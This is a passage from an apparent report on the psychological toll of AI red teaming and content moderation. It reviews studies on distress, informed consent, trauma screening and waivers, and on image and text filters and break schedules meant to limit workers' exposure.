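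Actors are a useful comparison because the harm they portray isn't real. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer so that medical trainees could practise on them. Some began to have similar symptoms in their daily lives, which Seton calls postdramatic stress. Other actors mistook a character's thoughts for their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. A few re-enacted parts of a role during psychosis.

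These individual cases don't show how often acting has such effects. The actors who worked with medical trainees played people who were suffering, so their symptoms don't show whether playing someone who harms others causes guilt. Acting is also more absorbing than most red teaming. An actor uses her voice, face and body and may rehearse a part for weeks, while a red teamer may adopt a persona for a sentence or two. A tester who spends days on extremist websites learning how people write there has more in common with an actor preparing for a part. But reading alone may be enough to change someone's views. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of content moderators who came to believe some of the fringe ideas they reviewed.

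Their most relevant comparison is with a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give another person electric shocks that were actually fake. Slater and co-workers replaced the victim with a computer-generated woman and asked participants to give her a stronger shock each time she made a mistake in a word-memory task. The participants knew that she wasn't real, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress and anxiety. People who communicated with her only through text reacted less strongly, though their stress still rose above its starting level.

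This experiment shows that people can be upset by harming someone who doesn't exist. It also suggests that red-teaming a model that speaks or appears on video could be more stressful than testing one that only writes. But the virtual woman was the victim, whereas a chatbot that agrees to write a threat is more like an accomplice. A closer comparison is a tester who insults a companion chatbot to see how it responds. Stress during an experiment also doesn't amount to illness. Pendse and colleagues write that harming virtual characters can cause extended distress, but the reactions they describe occurred during the task.

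### A before-and-after study in South Korea

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* provides more direct evidence, because its 20 participants actually red-teamed chatbots. They were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, which some people derogatorily call *jibangdae*. People who went to these universities are stereotyped as less able, which can hurt their chances of finding a job or a spouse. The researchers gave each participant 45 minutes to make ChatGPT or another chatbot express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They filled in the same questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

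| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | below .001 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | below .001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by one's group) | Rose | 0.71 | .005 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one regards one's group and one's place in it) | Fell | 0.47 | .049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | .241 |
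| Positive mood | No significant change | 0.08 | .708 |

(The paper gives no effect size for the last two measures, but they follow from its test statistics.)

Each effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it is large when almost everyone changes in the same direction, even if nobody changes much. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 people became more distressed. An effect of 0.47 would mean that about 14 came to think less of their group. These figures show that the task upset most participants, but not how much it upset them.

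The paper describes individual self-esteem as stable and suggests that participants may have protected it, for instance by seeing their pain as a contribution to other people's safety. The evidence for this is thin, because individual self-esteem did fall slightly, and a study of 20 people is probably too small to detect a real fall of that size. The fall in collective self-esteem was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had tested several other measures as well. The two results are too similar to show that the task affected participants' view of their group but not of themselves. Participants who reported more effort also tended to lose more individual self-esteem (a correlation of −.58).

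Five participants reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of disputing them. Two felt hurt and tense, as if their future might not turn out well. The other two felt drained and ashamed. Another participant described the chatbot's replies as the voice of the whole world, because its training data came from society. Moderators may be less prone to this reaction, since they can usually dismiss an insult as the opinion of whoever posted it.

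Most participants nevertheless looked back on the session positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Many felt less dependent on chatbots and better able to protect other people from them, which the researchers interpret as a greater sense of agency. Pride and hurt often went together. One participant found the replies hurtful but was proud of a complete attack, while another succeeded so well that it made her angry.

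The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of writing prompts from the effect of reading insults about one's own group. Many participants also based their prompts on discrimination they had experienced or witnessed. Remembering it for 45 minutes might have made them more distressed and more conscious of stigma even without a chatbot. The researchers could have tested these explanations by asking a second group to read the same conversations and a third to write about their memories of discrimination.

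Two of the interviews suggest that writing the prompts had an effect of its own. One man's attempts all failed, so he saw few of the replies the exercise was meant to produce, but he still felt ashamed of trying to make ChatGPT say he was inferior. A woman hesitated because the prompts conflicted with her values, and felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences of discrimination as her own. Both were reacting to what they had written, so someone who only read the chatbot's replies would have had no reason to feel the same way.

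It is also unclear how long any effects lasted. Participants answered the second set of questions before a breathing exercise and a debriefing, when they were probably at their most upset, and nobody measured their mood again. No participant reported lasting distress to the researchers, but people who felt bad may not have got in touch. The results may also understate the risk to other people, because the researchers had screened out applicants with symptoms such as sleep disturbance or hypervigilance. Employees who red-team for months face repeated exposure, and its effects can't be measured in a single session.

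### What red teamers told interviewers

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 content workers for AURA, including people who had red-teamed for longer. Seven of the 22 did red teaming, and six of those also labelled data or moderated content, so even they would find it hard to say which part of the job had affected them. One described having to generate the worst material on the internet as well as test, moderate and sift through it.

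Zhang and colleagues conclude that both viewing harmful content and adversarial red-teaming can cause moral injury. They also report that better red teamers could feel worse about themselves, which leaves open that some successful testers feel fine. This finding is based on workers' accounts, not on measurements of skill and guilt. Pendse and colleagues repeat the finding without the qualification, as though better testers generally felt worse.

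Pendse and colleagues also attribute poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance to red teamers, although AURA reports these for content workers in general. AURA's survey respondents rated their sleep at 3.5 out of 5 on average, between fair and good. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.6 out of 7. AURA gives these averages for all respondents, not for the nine red teamers among them. Two respondents did report that, outside working hours, they had intrusive thoughts and felt guilty about past decisions. Critics of red teaming fear this kind of reaction, but moderators and data labellers also make decisions they may regret.

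Survey respondents who spent longer with harmful content tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of .36 for hours a week and .43 for uninterrupted hours a day. Red teamers spent less time with this content than most other respondents, so based on exposure time alone, they should have slept better. If they slept just as badly, something else about the work might be responsible. Nine red teamers are too few to find out, but a larger survey could make the comparison quite easily.

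Some red teamers were not much affected. One said a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after an occasional session that produced a disturbing image. The same person thought that someone doing such work for six and a half hours a day would need compulsory breaks of this kind. Another didn't feel affected enough to use the support on offer. These accounts suggest that the amount of exposure matters for red teamers, as it does for moderators, regardless of any effect the role-play may add.

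Zhang and colleagues later presented their list of 11 challenges to 14 content workers in two workshops. Participants agreed most strongly with six of them, including psychological and physical symptoms, and least with three, including moral injury. This is evidence against moral injury being a common problem in content work generally, but it is weak evidence about red teaming, because only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

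### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

An earlier survey had a more cheerful result. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and co-workers at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot and asked them about their wellbeing. According to Pendse and colleagues, the crowdworkers felt positive about the tasks. The survey predates ChatGPT, and both the models and the work have changed a great deal since. But the result still needs an explanation, because the crowdworkers were deliberately producing harmful output, as the Korean participants were.

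Choice of topic may be part of it. Anthropic consulted trust and safety professionals on how to protect its crowdworkers, and Gillespie and colleagues cite the project as one source for measures such as content warnings, breaks and letting testers choose topics they feel they can handle. With that choice, a crowdworker who can't bear to read about child abuse could try to make the model give bad financial advice instead. The Korean participants had volunteered, but their only topic was a prejudice against people like them.

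The people who answered may also have been unusually comfortable with the work. Crowdworkers can generally stop doing tasks they dislike, so those who found the attacks upsetting may have left early or done few of them. The same problem affects surveys of moderators who are still in the job. An employee whose manager assigns her to a test of self-harm content can't opt out as easily.

How realistic the output is may also matter. The Korean participants tended to judge replies as more harmful when the replies sounded realistic and human. Some were at first amused by the chatbot's bluntness but stopped finding it funny as the replies became more lifelike and personal. A clumsier model from 2022 might have been easier to laugh off. If so, better models could make red teaming more distressing even when the topics and working hours stay the same.

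People can enjoy a task that also upsets them. The Korean participants' positive mood hardly changed during the session, while their negative mood rose sharply. If the researchers had asked only whether people enjoyed the task, they would have concluded that it was harmless. Anthropic's survey is therefore good evidence that short, voluntary red teaming can be a positive experience, but weaker evidence that it does no harm, particularly if guilt comes later, when people think back on what they wrote.

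### Deadlines and alarm about AI

Red teamers can also suffer from ordinary causes of burnout that have nothing to do with role-play or upsetting content and would be just as tiring for people who test other software. In the AURA interviews, one red teamer described a team that limited its weekly testing sessions but was always overbooked because the company was releasing so many features. Another was nervous about how the team would keep up with an expected increase in material. A third complained that people notice red teaming only when something goes wrong.

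Alarm about what AI systems can do is a separate problem. The *Financial Times* report of 22 September 2026 on strain at the UK AI Security Institute also covered people who develop advanced AI. The headline of 이's Korean article relaying the report describes developers going on sick leave and resigning one after another. Their work need not involve reading anything gruesome. An evaluator may become frightened because the code they have watched a model write for a week works.

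The headline's question, "Are we making a monster?", suggests guilt as well as fear. A developer may believe she is contributing to something dangerous. That is closer to moral injury than writing a pretend threat is, because the possible victims are real. Evaluators, by contrast, look for dangers so they can warn people about them, but they might still feel they have failed to prevent harm if a company releases a model despite their concerns.

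A news report about several people on leave can't show how common such problems are, or whether fear about AI causes them. Many researchers in other fields also work long hours under pressure and become anxious or depressed. To find out whether testing advanced AI is unusually hard on people, researchers would need to compare evaluators with staff who have similar workloads but study something less alarming. They would also need to ask about upsetting content, workload and fear of AI separately, because one employee may suffer from all three.

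### What carries over from content moderation

Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring moral injury and negative self-judgement both in people who generate harmful material and in people who only view it. An experiment could test whether writing prompts adds to the risk by randomly assigning volunteers to write their own prompts, run someone else's or only read the resulting conversations. Everyone would see similar output. If the people who wrote prompts felt guiltier or slept worse than the others over the following weeks, writing them would be the likely cause. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for an added risk rests on plausible theory, imperfect comparisons and a small number of interviews.

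| Aspect of the work | What evidence about moderators can show | What nobody has measured well in red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or viewing abuse, violence and hatred | Similar material can probably cause similar symptoms | How many testers have PTSD or depression |
| Frequency of exposure | Daily exposure is probably riskier than occasional exposure | Whether any amount is safe, and whether effects build up |
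| Working conditions | Heavy workloads and isolation are likely to make matters worse | Which conditions matter most |
| Playing the offender and writing prompts | Very little, because moderators don't do this | Whether it adds to the harm of reading the output, and for how long |
| Alarm about advanced AI | Very little, because the fear has a different cause | How common it is, and how often it leads to illness |

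## Informed consent to open-ended testing

Informed consent has four parts. People are told what they will do and how it could hurt them (disclosure), and they understand what that would mean for them (understanding). They can refuse without a serious loss (voluntariness), and they can stop partway through (withdrawal). Red teaming is often ordinary paid work rather than research, but these four parts are still a good way to judge whether a tester has given informed consent.

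### What a tester can know beforehand

A surgeon can tell a patient which complications an operation may cause and roughly how often they occur. Nobody running a red-teaming campaign can give a similar list of what a model will write, because the campaign exists to find that out. A slight change in a prompt can produce a very different reply, and testers invent new prompts as they go.

The organiser can still tell a tester which topics she will test, which she won't have to touch, whether the output will be text, pictures or sound, whether she will have to write as an abuser, and how long each session will last. It is harder to tell her how often she will see harmful content. *Worker Discretion Advised* reports a crowdsourcing platform executive's suggestion that platforms tell workers their chance of seeing a type of harmful content, such as one in 100. That could work for content moderators,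 whose employers know what turned up in last month's posts. A red teamer's exposure depends partly on her own skill, so an average will be too low for the best testers.

Clients may also want to keep a project secret. A tester doesn't need to know the client's name to decide whether she can bear to read about child abuse, so confidentiality is a poor excuse for a vague warning. Secrecy about the purpose of the work is a harder case. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok* that data workers who trained xAI's chatbot Grok began to hear users' sexual conversations with chatbots in 2025, because xAI wanted Grok to take part in such conversations. Someone might agree to draw out sexual material so that a developer can block it but refuse to help a chatbot produce more of it, and she can't make that choice if the client hides the purpose.

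### Why task designers say so little

*Locating Risk* examines how people who design tasks for crowdworkers decide what to tell those workers. The researchers interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nearly all had designed data-labelling tasks, and nine had asked workers to write adversarial prompts, which is a form of red teaming. The findings are therefore mainly about data workers.

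The designers had no common standard for when a task needed a warning, so they guessed how much workers could take. One assumed that regular internet use had already desensitised workers. Another went through the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. Their warnings also varied. One designer listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups", and another mentioned that there might be sensitive or controversial material. Only the third designer told workers how they might feel, warning that the task could cause fear and depression.

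Designers who gave no warning faced little risk of being penalized. One designer's company had guidelines on informing workers, but the designer said that nobody would face consequences for ignoring them. Another company's quality-assurance department checked every task before release, which seems to have been unusual. Some designers became more careful only after workers complained. One was astonished when a worker reported getting PTSD from a task. Another, believing that workers exaggerated their difficulties, had stopped collecting feedback.

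Two designers worried that extensive screening or warnings would leave them with too few workers. Others feared that a warning would distort the results. If a researcher wants to know whether people notice bias in a job advert, telling them to expect it may change what they notice. This is a problem for some labelling studies, but hardly for red teaming. A tester has to know that she is supposed to make the model produce racist abuse, so she learns nothing new from a warning about it. Inadequate warnings may even make the data worse, since one designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly.

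### Whether specific warnings put people off

*Worker Discretion Advised*, by the same lead researcher, included crowdworkers as well as designers and used co-design, in which people affected by a product help to plan it. In separate sessions of about an hour, 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives described tasks they knew and their ideal warnings. They then criticised and altered mock-ups. The warnings in these ranged from a simple "sensitive" label to one with examples and a severity scale, and the opt-out options ranged from none to filters for particular topics. The researchers kept the groups apart so that workers could speak freely about clients and platforms.

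Workers generally wanted to know exactly what a task contained, while several designers feared that such detail would drive people away. Neither study tested whether it does. A platform could test this by giving some workers a vague warning and others a specific one for the same task, then comparing how many accept, how many finish and how they feel afterwards. If fewer people accepted after the specific warning, that wouldn't necessarily count against it, because some of those who declined would be the people who most needed it.

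The word "sensitive" gives workers little information about what a task contains. One designer took it to mean private information about the worker. Another thought of cyberbullying, which might upset people who had experienced it, and a third thought of Netflix's warnings about nudity, violence and drugs. One task upset a worker although its designer had apparently seen nothing sensitive in it. Workers who use a broad filter to block everything "sensitive" also miss tasks that wouldn't trouble them.

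Warnings can themselves do some harm. *Worker Discretion Advised* cites research in which some content warnings made people more anxious before they saw the content, especially people who had experienced trauma. A warning is useful mainly because it lets people refuse, so if they can't refuse, it may only frighten them.

Both studies are small, and many participants came through referrals. Designers who care about ethics may have been keener to take part, so ordinary practice could be worse than these interviews suggest.

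### Judging one's own limits

People can read an accurate warning and still misjudge how the work will affect them. One crowdworker in *Worker Discretion Advised* realized they never wanted to see anyone injured again only after a task showed them a violent fight. Another had grown used to harmful material, and a designer worried that such numbness could stop workers from paying attention to their own wellbeing.

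Red teamers may find it hardest to predict how they will react to what they have written. A former moderator may know well how she copes with reading threats, but not how she will feel after writing 20 of them. She would probably learn more from a short practice session on a mild topic, followed by another chance to refuse, than from a longer form. The organiser could also ask her to explain in her own words what she might see and how she can stop, because a signature doesn't show whether she has understood either.

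A tester's consent can also go out of date. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material, but this had changed by the summer of 2025. Someone who took the job under the old rule had not agreed to the new one. A red-teaming project changes just as much when it moves from text to video, or from insults to child abuse. Testers then need a new description of the work and another chance to refuse it.

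### Refusing without losing income

A crowdworker who turns down a task may have no other paid work that afternoon. Some workers in *Worker Discretion Advised* preferred judging each task by its warning to using a filter, because a filter might leave them with less work. One said that many workers didn't care whether a task was sensitive and just wanted to get paid. Another was willing to lose tasks to protect their mental health, which is easier for workers with savings.

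Several designers worried that higher pay would make refusal harder through undue inducement, where an offer is so attractive that someone accepts risks against their better judgement. One designer thought extra money would lead sensitive people to take on explicit tasks without hesitating, and another suggested not publicising the higher rate. But workers need to know the rate to decide whether a task is worth doing, and low pay doesn't make their choice freer, because somebody who needs $50 by Friday will have to do more upsetting tasks if each one pays less.

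Workers need an acceptable alternative to be able to refuse a task. The platform executive proposed letting workers choose between a harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. That is better than no choice, but it makes people work more to avoid harm. Offering harmless work at the same hourly rate would remove this penalty, if the platform had enough of it. One worker already considered it almost impossible to avoid explicit content.

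A salaried tester who turns down a project on self-harm will still be paid that month, but her manager may hold the refusal against her at her next review. Under Google's standards for the companies that supply its content moderators, a supplier should respond within one business day when a moderator asks to leave sensitive work, and the request shouldn't affect pay, performance ratings or job opportunities. However, the supplier only has to consider giving the moderator other work.

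The standards also let suppliers decide whether to apply them to other staff whose exposure varies, so whether someone gets a warning may depend on their job title. Rachel Sawyer, who had a contract to rate the output of Google's AI, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that nobody had warned her about distressing content or asked her to sign a consent form. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, she also said that neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned content moderation. Google expects suppliers to name the sensitive work in moderators' job descriptions and give examples at the interview.

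Even a clear warning doesn't make a task voluntary. Workers suing the data company Scale AI in the United States say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to commit suicide, poison someone or commit murder, according to court documents described in *New Report by AFP*. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told the news agency that it always warns workers. It could have warned these workers and still required them to do the tasks.

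### Stopping partway through

One of the designers in *Locating Risk* assured workers that they could leave at any time without it counting against them. Workers who left would lose their pay for the task.

Under this rule, the pressure to continue grows as the task goes on and the worker sees more distressing material. Suppose a one-hour task pays $20. A worker who becomes distressed after ten minutes loses only ten minutes' work by leaving. After 50 minutes, she can earn the full $20 by enduring ten more, a rate of $120 an hour. If the client paid for time worked, she would already have earned $16.67, and staying would bring her only $3.33 more.

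A crowdworker in *Worker Discretion Advised* described a task with a section so sensitive that it caused them stress. They wanted to skip that section but felt they had to finish it. Several workers thought that people who stop because of upsetting content should get at least part of the payment. One designer agreed, saying that incomplete work could still be useful. This should apply even more to red teaming, where someone who stops after six attempts has usually delivered six separate results.

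Workers also fear for their reputation on the platform, which can affect the tasks they get later. Clients can prevent this by not marking unfinished work as a failure. They should also ask people why they stopped. One designer who took part in *Locating Risk* used a platform that showed the feedback form only to workers who completed a task, so the designer never heard from anyone who had left in distress. Another designer adapted a survey tool to show the form whenever someone tried to leave early.

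### A consent procedure from South Korea

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* addressed several of these problems in a study that asked 20 people to red-team chatbots for prejudice against their own universities. The recruitment notice, which drew 117 applicants, warned that the study might involve sensitive or offensive content about their education. The researchers screened applicants for signs of trauma, turned away seven for this reason and told them where to find counselling.

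At the start of the session, a researcher explained the consent form aloud and continued only if the participant agreed again. Participants could pause or stop at any time, for any reason, and still receive the full $38. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched over a video link for signs of distress and could also end the session. After 45 minutes of testing, participants had a break with a breathing exercise. The researchers then interviewed them, explained the purpose of the study, told them that discomfort was a natural reaction and gave them details of free counselling.

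Five of the 20 still had reactions that worried the researchers. That doesn't make their consent invalid, because consent lets people decide whether to take a risk but doesn't remove the risk. But the recruitment notice could have been more direct. It said that people might encounter offensive content, although producing such content was the aim.

A company could copy the notice, the spoken consent and the debriefing quite cheaply. Full pay for people who stopped early cost the researchers little, because only one participant did so, leaving ten of the 900 paid minutes unused. Anonymous crowdworkers might be more tempted to start many tasks and leave immediately, in which case a client could pay for time worked instead.

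Live monitoring is harder to copy. The researchers acknowledge that their safeguards were feasible mainly because the study was small. A company with hundreds of testers would need many trained observers, and an employee may hide her distress from anyone who reports to her manager. An independent counsellor whom testers can call during a session would cost less, but someone who has begun to believe the chatbot's insults, as one Korean participant did, may not think to call. The researchers didn't compare their safeguards, so a company can't tell from this study which it could safely leave out.

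### Screening people for trauma

The Korean researchers screened applicants with the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire about reactions to traumatic events. This was a sensible precaution for a task that would remind people of discrimination, but the study can't show whether it worked. The five people with worrying reactions had all passed the screening, and the seven who failed it never did the task, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted worse.

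Screening can also remove people whose experience makes them good testers. On the Korean application form, the researchers asked people how prejudice against their universities had made them feel bad, because they wanted testers whom discrimination had hurt but who had no symptoms of trauma. A company that tests a chatbot's dieting advice may want testers who have recovered from eating disorders, but a blanket rule against psychiatric histories would exclude them.

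One designer in *Locating Risk* avoided screening tools to include marginalised people. Another chose not to limit a task to workers who had opted in to sensitive content, because the project needed the raw reactions of people with a certain sensitivity. The second choice is much harder to defend, since the task could reach people who had never said they were willing. A platform representative in *Worker Discretion Advised* preferred to reserve self-harm tasks for experts, and thought that people with experience in, for example, counterterrorism would be better prepared. Experience may help, but many of the moderators who scored high for depression were also experienced.

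Screening also gives employers health information that they could misuse, for instance to reject an applicant or get rid of an employee. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers from asking applicants about disabilities before offering them a job. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's human resources department told its data team to ask candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. That question is about willingness rather than health, but a candidate who needs the job has a strong reason to say yes.

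It would be safer for an independent clinician to discuss the work with each tester in private, once the tester has been hired. With the tester's permission, the clinician could tell the employer which topics not to assign her, without saying why. The tester could then continue to test other things.

### Acknowledging a risk and waiving a right

A signed form can serve the employer more than the worker. *YouTube moderators are being forced to sign a statement acknowledging the job* (Newton, 2020), an article in The Verge, describes a two-page document that Accenture distributed to YouTube moderators in Austin, Texas, in December 2019. Those who signed it acknowledged that the work could affect their mental health and even lead to PTSD, and promised to tell a supervisor or human resources adviser if they believed this was happening. NDTV reported that Accenture had asked Facebook moderators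 in Europe to sign a similar form.

Accenture described signing as voluntary, but two employees told Newton that they had been threatened with dismissal if they refused. Under the document's terms, employees could also be dismissed for not following its requirements. Accenture later gave a different account, published by MyJoyOnline, in which only new staff had to sign and existing staff received the form as an update.

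The form improved on a vague warning by naming a specific illness, but it came too late for existing staff. Some had already done the job for more than a year, and one told Newton that they would never have taken it if they had known how it would affect their mental health. Reporting symptoms, as the form required, was also risky for staff, because the form included a remark that the job was not for everyone. Lawyers told Newton that making employees disclose a health condition in this way might be illegal. Accenture denied that it was asking for medical information.

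The passages that Newton quotes from such documents record that the worker knew of a risk, but they do not waive legal claims. *Revealed*, by the campaign group Foxglove, calls the documents release forms, which suggests that workers did give up claims. Hugh Baran, a lawyer at the National Employment Law Project, thought that such a form might discourage injured workers from suing. He added that employers would remain liable for harm caused by the job, whatever people had signed.

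A waiver takes away a right and need not mention any danger. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites a 2024 *Intercept Brasil* report that a crowdwork platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Siddiqui and colleagues use "waiver" for a document that xAI gave its data workers in 2025. The document warned that the content might be traumatising and asked workers to pledge to work with it, but the published extracts don't show whether they gave up any claims. Even if they didn't, a pledge to continue conflicts with their freedom to stop.

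Under Google's standards, moderators sign to confirm that they understand what support is available and how to ask for other work. Accenture's form explained which illnesses the work might cause, but Google's standards don't require suppliers to do this. Red teamers need both kinds of information before they accept the job.

### The minimum for adequate consent

A consent process for red teamers should contain at least the following:

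| What the organiser should provide | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A description of the topics, medium, purpose and role-play, with examples, before anyone accepts the work | Designers use words such as "sensitive" in different ways, and Sawyer's job description didn't mention moderation |
| A plain statement that the output is unpredictable, with a list of topics that are off limits | Nobody can list in advance what a model will write |
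| An account of possible psychological effects, including guilt about one's own prompts | Accenture's moderators in Austin learned of the PTSD risk after they had started |
| A practice session, a check on understanding and a second chance to refuse | People may discover their limits only during the work |
| A new agreement whenever the topic, medium or purpose changes | xAI changed its practice on sexual material after people had joined |
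| Other work at the same rate for anyone who refuses | Refusal can cost a crowdworker income and an employee a good review |
| Permission to skip or stop, with pay for time worked and no bad rating | Payment only on completion puts the most pressure on people near the end |
| Confidential health advice from someone independent of management | Employers could misuse screening results or reports of symptoms |
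| A form that leaves all legal claims intact | Some platforms make workers give up legal rights |
| A named person who checks warnings before release and answers complaints, including from people who stopped | Designers may face no consequences for poor warnings and never hear from those who left |

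## Reducing how much harmful material people see

People who agree to look at harmful material may not need to see all of it or see it in full detail. A moderator can often recognise a beheading in a small greyscale video with the sound off. Employers can also limit how long people spend on such material, or have software screen it first. Most experiments on these measures involved moderators, or online workers acting as moderators, rather than red teamers.

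### Greyscale and blurred images

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019), a study by two Google employees, tested greyscale and blur filters on the company's moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks and filtered images for the next two. The 76 who got greyscale images reported more positive moods than before and still caught the most violent pictures. The 37 who got blurred images reported less positive moods and found the blur irritating, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over it. Negative moods didn't change in either group. Everyone saw the unfiltered images first, so the better mood with greyscale could be partly due to an easier fortnight or to moderators expecting a filter to help.

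In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested whether a blur works better when people can control it. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, $1.71 each to sort three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Each worker used one of six displays, then rated statements such as "I would feel emotionally drained from this work".

| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel emotionally drained |
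|---|---|---|
| No blur | n/a | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider to reduce it | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, each click uncovers a small area for good | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, the mouse uncovers a small area while it hovers there | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

People misjudged many more images when they couldn't remove the blur. Accuracy was close to normal with the three adjustable displays, and no display significantly changed how long the task took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover display, whose users had significantly lower exhaustion scores than people who saw unblurred images. The slider significantly improved positive mood. Clicking to uncover a picture piece by piece seems to have been tiring in itself.

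These workers had spent about 15 minutes on nine images and were predicting how a whole job would feel. The percentages also imply that only 30 to 40 people used each display. None of the adjustable displays changed negative mood.

Fixed filters gave no measurable protection in two later experiments with online workers. In the first, 309 people were randomly assigned to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in colour, in greyscale or slightly blurred. Anxiety and mood worsened about equally in all three groups, and intrusive memories were about equally frequent. In the second, 365 people chose how to view the images. Seventy per cent picked the unmodified versions, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Most of those who picked a filter thought it had softened the images, but their anxiety and mood were no better than anyone else's.

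The blur in these experiments may not have helped because it was light enough for people to spot nearly all the clear violations. Someone who can tell that a blurred shape is a corpse already knows the most disturbing thing about the picture. People who saw blurred images also said they worked hard to imagine the missing details. Neither experiment tested a blur that people could lift from one small area at a time, so the hover display is still worth offering, but it should be optional and fast. Mihalache and Szostak (2025) warn in *Wellbeing-Centered UX* that people are unlikely to use a filter that slows them down or makes them less accurate, and that it can become another source of frustration.

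### Smaller pictures and muted sound

Some moderators shrink pictures or turn off the sound on their own initiative. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators said media had a much greater psychological effect with sound. These are personal accounts rather than trial results, but muting has almost no downside, since a moderator can turn the sound back on when the decision depends on what somebody says. Facebook gave its moderators settings for muting and blurring in May 2019.

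A red teamer who tests a voice chatbot could read a transcript first, which would probably be quicker and would spare her from hearing threats in a lifelike voice. But a transcript can't show whether the tone is menacing or whether the voice imitates a real person, so she would still have to listen to some replies. Limiting exposure is easier with an image generator, because the tester can start with a thumbnail and enlarge it only if she can't tell whether the model complied.

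### Why text is harder to filter

Printing a threat in grey doesn't make it less threatening, and blurring it until it is unreadable makes it impossible to judge. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the words themselves. They had 80 people, 11 of whom had worked as moderators, judge 100 comments from Korean news sites, half of them hateful. For one group of 20, a language model had replaced offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, in a comment blaming women for Korea's downfall, "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". For a second group, a grey box covered the name of the people under attack. A third group got both changes and could click to see the original words. A fourth saw the original comments with those words marked.

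People who read modified comments rated them as less hateful, and all four groups made the correct decision 75% to 80% of the time. But reading modified comments left people in no better mood and no less tired than reading the originals. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. As with the image filters, participants thought better of the tool than their scores would suggest, and in interviews they described it as a buffer that gave them time to prepare.

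The lower severity ratings would be a problem in red teaming, because milder wording could lead red teamers to underrate the risk in a reply. They also need the exact words to work out which part of a request got past the safeguards and what to try next, and a filter can't hide the prompts they write themselves.

Software could hide most of a long reply once the first lines show that the model has complied. That would be enough to test whether a chatbot will write racist abuse at all, but not to test its advice on self-harm, where the danger may depend on details further down.

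### Daily limits and breaks

A two-hour daily limit on exposure is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't support any particular limit for moderators or red teamers. Surveys have found conflicting results on whether hours of exposure predict symptoms, and none assigned people to longer or shorter hours.

How to spread those hours over the week is just as uncertain. Moderators who came across distressing material every day were worse off than those who did so weekly. A tester with five hours of such work a week could do one hour each day, or do all five on Tuesday, which would avoid daily exposure but make for a gruelling day. An employer with two similar teams could compare the schedules quite cheaply.

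Working hours are a crude measure of testers' exposure to harmful material, because one hour of testing may produce 30 graphic replies and the next none. An employer could use testers' own records of what they find to count the violent or abusive replies each of them has read, and limit exposure by that number instead.

Pendse and colleagues borrow an idea from conflict photographers, who compare traumatic images to radiation, where the harm depends on the dose. Photographers learn to watch for signs that they have had too much, such as drinking more, becoming tearful or missing deadlines. Watching for these signs could account for differences between people that a fixed limit ignores. But Mihalache and Szostak point out that monitoring your own emotions is hard while you concentrate on a demanding task. They propose software that prompts a break after a certain time or after severe material,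 with settings that moderators can change. Drawing on research into other kinds of work, they suggest that emotionally taxing tasks may call for breaks of 20 minutes or more, while repetitive screen work often benefits from short, frequent ones.

Filling the breaks with something pleasant has had mixed results. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, asked 387 people with moderation experience to judge 200 invented text posts, with a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, 126 people saw pictures of baby animals, 123 saw beautiful landscapes and 138 saw no pictures. People who had worked longer as moderators had a more negative experience of the task. Cook and colleagues think accumulated negative emotions probably cancelled out most of the pictures' benefit. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes the findings more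 strongly, as higher stress among people with at least two years' experience and a reversal of the pictures' effect.

Experienced moderators might have found the task more stressful anyway, so a link between experience and stress doesn't show that pictures of baby animals upset them. All three groups had breaks, so comparing them can't show whether the breaks helped. The breaks also totalled only about five minutes. Park and colleagues mention another experiment, in which people who labelled videos of car accidents felt less negative after watching pleasant clips during their breaks. The two experiments differed too much in material and tasks to tell why one approach worked better.

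### Rotation and opt-outs

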